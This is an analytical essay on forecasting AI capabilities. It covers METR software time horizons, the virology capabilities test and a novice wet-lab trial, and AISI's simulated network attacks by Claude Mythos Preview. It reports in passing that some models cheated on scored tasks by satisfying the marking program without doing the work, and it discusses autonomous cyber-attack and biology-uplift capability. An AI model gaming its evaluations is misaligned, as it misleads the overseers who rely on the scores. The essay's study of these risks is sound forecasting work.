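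Forecasting a capability could give defenders more time than delaying the release of open-weight models. On the calendar above, a defender who starts when the laboratory publishes its results has 4 to 10 months. If developers held back open-weight models for another three months, the defender would have 7 to 13 months. A clear forecast one year before publication would give the defender 16 to 22 months, but such a forecast is often impossible.

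Toner doesn't claim the buffer will always be long enough. If AI advances very quickly, several threats could arrive together, and the operators of power grids and water systems may find it too hard to change their security practices in time. She also thinks adaptation would work less well against AI systems that escape human control.

She also worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. R1 was nearly an example of this in mathematics. DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. A month later it published R1 and the method that had raised the same base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Anyone with enough computing power could then apply the method to weights they already had. No one can recall a downloaded model, so there may be no buffer for a capability that needs only a better training method.

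The buffer may also be shorter than Toner assumed. She wrote that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI estimates that this takes 6 to 12 months. Tuning models to benchmarks could explain part of the difference, but probably not a whole year of it.

### Available to anyone, used by few

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates diffusion, when a capability becomes available, from use, when someone does something with it. Harm follows use, and people can intervene at each stage. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff. Without anyone restricting the model, the company can make staff addresses harder to find, train employees to recognise such messages, and limit what a single stolen password gives access to.

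The same separation explains why a capability available to everyone may have little effect on the economy for years. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will change the labour market slowly. Before a new capability affects an industry, somebody has to build a product around it, firms have to reorganise their work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. They cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees because economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment has risen even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. That evidence fits slow diffusion, but it would look much the same if rapid change were about to begin.

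Kapoor and Narayanan don't extend this argument to misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They rely on defence instead. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they became standard tools for defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Since open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, they think that restricting access can gain a little time at most and that governments should use it to make society more resilient.

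But defenders adopt new tools slowly, for the same reasons other organisations do. A hospital needs a budget, a supplier and trained staff before it can use AI to check its network, while a criminal can start on the day the weights are released. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that the improvements they recommend won't happen without investment and planning. They suggest AI-assisted security testing for these institutions, and rewards for experts who find flaws in products made outside the technology industry.

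## Software tasks: a public trend that ran ahead of its own forecast

In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The paper gave outsiders a trend in practical work that they could extend into the future, which they had lacked with reasoning models. The length of the software tasks that the best AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Less than a year later, the best system was 13 months ahead of that trend.

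### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI models. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all have clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its results, describes the people as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They work as quickly as they can. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

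Each model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as satisfying the marking program without doing the work. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, which can be written as:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task and σ is the same S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues used for benchmark scores. The fitted parameters are β, the steepness of the decline, and h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon.

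For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which imply a β of about 0.4. On this curve, the model would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 39% of ten-hour tasks. Because the curve is shallow, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If the whole curve shifted so that the model completed 55% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, its 50% horizon would rise to about 6 hours 50 minutes.

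A time horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

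### Twelve hours, 13 months early

When METR published the trend, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025. Its horizon was about one hour. If the horizon doubles every D months, the time it takes to grow from h₀ to h₁ is:

months = D × log₂(h₁ / h₀)

A time horizon must double about 3.58 times (log₂ 12) to grow from one hour to twelve. At seven months per doubling, that would take 25 months, until March 2027. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

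| | Horizon in February 2026 | Date of a 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.3 hours | March 2027 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 8 hours | April 2026 |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours (5 to 66) | February 2026 |

METR also said in 2025 that the doubling time might have fallen to about four months in 2024. A reader who used this faster rate would have expected Opus 4.6's result only two months later than it came. Both rates were too slow, since 3.58 doublings in 12 months means one every 3.3 months. But the faster rate gives 8 hours for Opus 4.6, which is well inside the measured interval, while the slower rate gives 3.3 hours, which is below it. Reconciling the slower rate with the measurement would also require assuming that METR had substantially underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

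METR changed its method twice during this year, so part of the gap could come from the measurements themselves. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and began running them on different software. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by only 7%. Still, the gap is similar on the old tasks alone, where the best horizon rose from 56 minutes in February 2025 to 289 minutes with Opus 4.5 that November. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached 289 minutes in July 2026, eight months later than it did.

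In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is the corrected figure, so the original could have been as high as 15. A 20% cut equals only about a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress.

Someone who kept updating the forecast would have done better. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. At Greenblatt's rate, the horizon would reach 12 hours in late June 2026, four to five months later than it actually did. He had earlier thought a horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was a real possibility, so his expectations had been too high.

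In this case, outsiders had about 11 months of notice, from METR's paper in March 2025 to the release of Opus 4.6. A planner who relied on the seven-month doubling would have expected two years of notice. METR added Opus 4.6 to its page on 20 February, the same month the model was released. METR says measuring a model takes at least one or two weeks, and it doesn't measure every model. When it updated the page in May 2026, it still had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

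### Why estimates of the doubling time differ

METR's own estimates range from three months to more than six.

| Models included | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The expanded-task figure for the whole period uses old measurements for the three earliest models. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. Starting the fit in a later year gives a faster rate, which suggests that progress sped up, but it also leaves fewer models to fit a line to.

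The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The expanded set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for newer models, which made the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It considers the new set better but has no fixed rule for which tasks belong in it.

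Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the growth in those years may overstate the improvement in ability. This can't explain the rapid growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes.

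The required success rate is another choice. METR reports very similar trends at 50% and 80%, but it reads both horizons from a curve with only two adjustable numbers, so they aren't independent measurements. METR (2026) warns that getting better at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the whole curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks even if the model does them as well as before. This may partly explain why Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon but an 80% horizon no longer than those of older models.

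### Whether the faster rate will last

To extend the recent trend, a forecaster needs some idea of why it sped up. It is hard to check training compute, the obvious explanation, because few of the models with a measured horizon have a public compute estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, estimates recent horizon growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large part.

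Another possible explanation for the faster trend is that AI is speeding up its own development. That would make a slowdown less likely, because the doubling time could keep shrinking. In November 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR thought that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If spending is the cause, whether the doubling time keeps shrinking depends on how long budgets can keep growing.

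Outsiders can't settle this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

METR compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise towards infinity at a fixed date. It saw no sign of growth levelling off. But a curve that will later level off looks almost exactly like an exponential at first, so this was weak evidence about when growth might slow.

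### Running out of hard tasks

METR can locate a model's horizon only if its tests include enough tasks that the model usually fails, and by February 2026 they included too few. Even the expanded set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the upper end of the model's interval is as high as 66 hours. METR (2026) called the set "nearly saturated" in its February progress report.

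METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May with an estimate of "at least 16 hours", and posted a notice alongside it saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Plotting the model at exactly 16 hours would have made the trend appear to slow down, but the estimate had no upper limit.

The next result was even harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Counting these runs as failures gives a lower horizon than counting them as successes. Neither method is clearly right, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

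Some analysts now estimate horizons from the ECI instead. According to Naam, each five-point rise in the ECI has corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. The ECI has been rising 14 points a year, which would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the faster rates that METR measured directly. A forecaster can infer from this that general progress has continued since METR's tests ran out of hard tasks, but can't confirm that five points still correspond to one doubling for tasks that take days, because nobody has reliably measured horizons that long.

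METR has also tried a measure with no fixed top score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. These are rough figures from one contest, but the measure can show further improvement as long as the contest record can still be beaten.

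METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It used tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

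### Clean tasks and real work

Critics of the time horizon say its tasks are too unlike real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He lists differences that METR had already acknowledged. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The models never have to cooperate or compete with anyone and rarely have to conserve a scarce resource, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences.

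METR accepts most of this. Its original paper found that models did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the results as a whole instead of using an automatic test. METR compares the people it timed to new employees, who start with no knowledge of a project. Someone who already knows the project might do the same work much faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

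METR defends the trend by arguing that it extends beyond METR's own tasks. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of work, including driving and using a computer. Horizons in these areas also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If so, an outsider could apply the growth rate to more kinds of work than the horizon length itself.

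Naam uses recent data from inside the laboratories for a partial check. He calculates that AI at Google completes real research tasks with 80% success when they would take a person about 9 minutes, and AI at OpenAI when they would take about 16 minutes. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest if extended.

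OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows faster progress at lower success rates. The first two rows of this table are OpenAI's estimates. The other two come from a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through those estimates, with 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes as the typical task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
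| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon for real research doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% figures are rough because they lie far outside the range of the data, but they agree well with Naam's. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them. Still, both sides seem partly right, since METR's growth rate roughly holds for real work if succeeding half the time is good enough, but someone who needs reliable results would see the slow progress Naam describes.

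METR answers the objection that 50% is too low a standard by saying that it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately. Doing so would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a trend similar to that of the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has done so on its own tasks. The OpenAI figures suggest that this may not hold for messier work.

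### Few tasks and few timings

The trend also depends on a small amount of data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where the original set had just 14 tasks. A laboratory that trained its models on similar topics could raise their horizon without a comparable improvement elsewhere. One of the METR paper's authors, replying to comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, wrote that they had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. METR (2026) published a note by one of the main authors, who thinks many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

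Human timings are scarcest for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions about the human times. Allowing for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

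The doubling time is more robust because it doesn't change if the error affects all tasks by the same factor. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for example, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

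### From a trend to a date

Suppose that in February 2026 a planner wanted to know when AI would be able to complete, with a 50% success rate, software tasks that take a person a working month (160 hours). The answer depends on the true time horizon of Opus 4.6 and on which of METR's doubling times the planner uses.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
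|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | April 2027 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 12 hours | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 66 hours | May 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |

The dates span almost two and a half years, even though all are calculated assuming steady exponential growth. The middle row, which uses METR's central estimate, runs from January 2027 to February 2028. A reasonable forecast would be 2027, with a real chance of being off by a year in either direction. That is accurate enough to decide whether to start a two-year programme of repairs now, but not to set the month when it must be finished.

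The forecast also covers only software tasks with clear instructions and an automatic test. To apply it to a particular job, such as finding flaws in a hospital's network, the planner would need to know how that job's horizon compares with METR's. If horizons double every four months, a tenfold difference would shift the date the ability arrives by about 13 months, later if the job's horizon is shorter and earlier if it is longer.

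## Virology questions: a milestone forecast after it had been passed

METR's trend exists because METR has given successive models the same tasks. Practical virology had no such public series. The first results of a difficult virology test, published in April 2025, showed that AI models had overtaken the typical expert more than a year earlier. In a long survey that ended in February 2025, most of the biologists and superforecasters expected AI to reach a harder milestone on the same test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April.

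### How virologists and models scored

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well someone can help troubleshoot virology experiments. Virologists learn this skill largely from colleagues. According to TIME, safety experts had long considered the difficulty of such troubleshooting a significant obstacle for terrorists trying to make a biological weapon.

In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, describes how it built the test. It recruited 68 virologists, who wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer with a web search. This left 322 questions, about two-thirds of them with an image. SecureBio also left out some material it judged too hazardous.

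To get a human score, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the areas they had named as their strengths, and they averaged 22.1%. The best model, o3, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions they were given.

Experts scored so low partly because the test's right answers were those a few virologists had agreed on, and individual virologists often answered differently. SecureBio thinks the models do well because they have absorbed the views of many specialists, so asking one model is somewhat like asking a group of experts. The agreed answer could also be wrong, and SecureBio found a few cases where AI models consistently disagreed with it.

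SecureBio also tested older models. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. If the April 2025 results were the first public evidence, the advance notice was about minus 14 months. A well-informed outsider might have guessed this earlier from progress on other biology tests, but many of those tested textbook knowledge, and SecureBio's own staff were surprised.

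### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they estimated the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated how that probability would change in 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

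In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The experts' median probability rose from 0.3% with no scenario assumed to 1.5% in this one. The superforecasters' estimate rose less, from 0.38% to 0.7%, according to the blog post *AI and Biological Risk*.

The survey also asked when AI would reach this level, and the median answer was after 2030. When the experts answered, nobody knew how well a team of virologists would score. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, explains that the institute had human teams take the test because the experts had linked this milestone to such a large increase in risk. The institute found that o3 already matched the best team.

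AI had certainly passed the median individual expert by the time the survey closed, but it is less clear whether it had passed the team milestone. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, two months after the survey closed, but had announced results for an earlier version in December 2024, just as the survey began. So OpenAI may have had a model that could match the team while people were still answering. Either way, the median forecast was more than five years too late.

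### How so many informed people missed it

Nobody who answered the survey had access to a score. According to TIME, they did not know that Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, one of the study's authors, was testing models on these questions.

The people who could have judged the models' advice weren't asking for it. After building the test, SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether they used language models in their work, and all said no. Almost all thought a model as good as they were would make them much more productive, but such models had already been on sale for months. Many other people used the models every day but couldn't tell good advice about a failed virology experiment from bad.

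Published studies also gave careful readers in December 2024 reason to expect slow progress. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review that appeared as the survey began, describes two experiments on whether AI helps people plan a biological attack. RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found a statistically significant benefit over using the internet alone. OpenAI's experiment used GPT-4, already an old model by the time of the survey.

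*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a critical forum post, reports that the institute invited about 1,500 experts, told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and got 46 completed surveys, or 3%. The post argues that so small a share can't represent the field. The low response rate is a serious problem for the risk estimates, but it probably doesn't explain why the forecast date was too late. People willing to spend that long on a survey about AI and pandemics were presumably more interested in AI than the average virologist, so the other 97% might well have given later dates.

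Forecasters could have extended the trend in scores, but someone had to measure it first. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period. If anyone had published these scores as the models came out, the survey's participants could have seen them approach and pass the human average. Running about a hundred questions on a new model costs very little. Most of the work was finding dozens of virologists and getting them to write and check the questions.

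### What had become feasible

A high VCT score means that a model can give good answers to an expert's questions. Making a virus also requires materials, equipment, skilled hands and a good deal of patience. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new model in November 2026, still uses the test, but states that it measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. (The test has changed as well. The version in that report has 279 questions, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025.)

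Beginners can get some of this knowledge from AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little training in biology did computer-based tasks that involved no lab work. Scale AI, which took part in the study, reports that those with AI did better than those with only internet search, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on standard tasks that together represent part of the process of building a virus. A random half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology requests switched off.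 The other half had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models beforehand, but the staff taught them nothing about laboratory work except safety. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

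With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. They had planned for much higher success rates, of about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

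There were some signs that AI helped. On one of the core tasks, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data fit anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit, but they make a tenfold benefit very unlikely, at least for these models and users.

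### Forecasters erred the other way in the laboratory

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median predictions for the core sequence.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
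| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test. They then overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Virologists made the largest error, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though only 17 took part.

The two surveys also suggest that passing the test seemed less alarming once a model had done it. In the first, experts said that the yearly risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic would be 1.5% if AI matched the best team. By the time of the second, AI had done so and the results were public, but the median risk estimate was 0.3%, the same as the experts' original baseline. It fell to 0.2% after participants learned how the laboratory trial had turned out. The comparison is loose, because the groups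 were different and the questions were not quite identical.

### What the trial can show about newer models

The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. How far its result applies to them depends on why the AI group did no better, and Hong and colleagues discuss several possible reasons.

If the models' mistakes were the main problem, newer models could help much more. The models often gave wrong recommendations on one of the core tasks, and beginners couldn't tell. If the problem was that beginners didn't know how to use the models, practice and better software might solve it. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, which could have shown a model what their experiment looked like. But people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, which is some evidence against this explanation.

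If physical skill was the main obstacle, better written advice would make less difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. The trial can't separate these explanations. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, and note that it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do.

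Parry and colleagues asked their participants what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. After seeing the 2025 results, participants gave median forecasts for the AI group of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those are small increases given how much the models will probably change, and they may repeat the first survey's mistake. No comparable trial of beginners using 2026 models seems to have appeared by October 2026, so nobody can check the forecasts yet.

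### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to protect their models before the trial had any results. Both have internal rules that require stricter safeguards once a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Anthropic calls the stricter level ASL-3, and OpenAI calls the corresponding rating "High".

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold for those safeguards, though it did not claim that the model had done so. *AI and Biological Risk* describes one of Anthropic's tests, in which participants planning how to obtain a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with the model as without it. Anthropic had set its threshold for significant risk at five times. But the group without AI scored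 25%, so a fivefold increase would have meant a score of 125%. It is unclear how Anthropic chose the threshold.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" make known biological threats. In July, as a precaution, it treated its new ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology. When it released GPT-5 in August, it still said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

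Unlike benchmark scores alone, these ratings showed outsiders when the companies could no longer rule out the danger. A company can keep its ordinary safeguards while its model does badly on tests, because someone who gets poor advice probably won't get far. Once the model beats most experts, the company can no longer rely on that, but it still has no proof that a beginner could use the advice, and the danger may not be real until long afterward.

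The trial offers a partial check, since its participants could use Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. It found no large benefit. That doesn't make the precautions a mistake, because the companies had to consider the most capable person who might misuse a model, and the trial tested ordinary beginners.

Precautionary notice is most useful to people whose defences take a long time to prepare. The experts in the first survey put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. When TIME reported on the survey, the law did not require these makers to screen the sequences they received. An AI company can add safeguards to its own models quickly, and the Center for AI Safety says xAI did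 so after the VCT results. But open-weight models have typically matched closed ones within 4 to 10 months, so one with o3's general ability was due between August 2025 and February 2026. AI companies' safeguards on their own closed models would not apply to it.

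## Autonomous network attacks: Claude Mythos Preview

When AI models began to beat virologists, the companies added safeguards and kept selling the models. In April 2026, however, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to organisations that would use it for defence. The same month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

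Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). That is a little longer than the month in Shlegeris's account, but shorter than the 2.5 months by which he thinks insiders are usually ahead. Some people at Anthropic knew even earlier that the model would be strong. Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking whether a model might damage the company's systems before letting staff use it widely.

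### What outsiders knew before April

AISI has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, and it measures their time horizons much as METR does. In late 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months, as an upper bound, so progress might have been faster. Also in 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, the kind that typically requires ten years' experience. AISI cautioned readers against treating any of this as a forecast.

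In February 2026, AISI calculated a new doubling time of 4.7 months, using data since late 2024 and a success rate of 80%. It kept this estimate internal until May, when it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Outsiders who followed AISI's work therefore had only the earlier, slower estimate when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

OpenAI had given a warning on 5 February, when its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated a new model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first time the company had done so at a launch. This was a precaution, as it had been with biology the year before. Forecasters had also underestimated the best score on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, which was another reason to expect faster progress.

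| Date | Event | Did the public know? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI estimates a doubling time of 8 months | Yes, from its trends report |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity | Yes |
| February 2026 | AISI revises the doubling time to 4.7 months | Not until May |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | Not until 7 April |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Yes |
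| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity | Yes |

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Most tests of hacking ability are short exercises, each on a single skill, but a real attack on an organisation requires dozens of steps across many computers. To test whether models can carry out such an attack, AISI built a *cyber range*, a simulated network for them to attack. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish.

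AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results from ten attempts per model, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished three times, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

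The simulated company was an easy target. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

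AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, finished The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six successes is hard to distinguish from chance, but the Cooling Tower range had gone from unsolved to solved within weeks. Outsiders who track only release dates would miss this improvement, which AISI pointed out came from a later version of the same model, without a new release.

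### How much warning the scores gave

An average of 16 steps out of 32 sounds as though Opus 4.6 was only halfway there, but on a long chain of steps it can be much closer. Suppose that every step is equally hard, the model succeeds at each with probability p, and its first failure ends the attempt. Then:

average steps completed = p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

chance of finishing = p³²

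The table compares this simple model with AISI's results.

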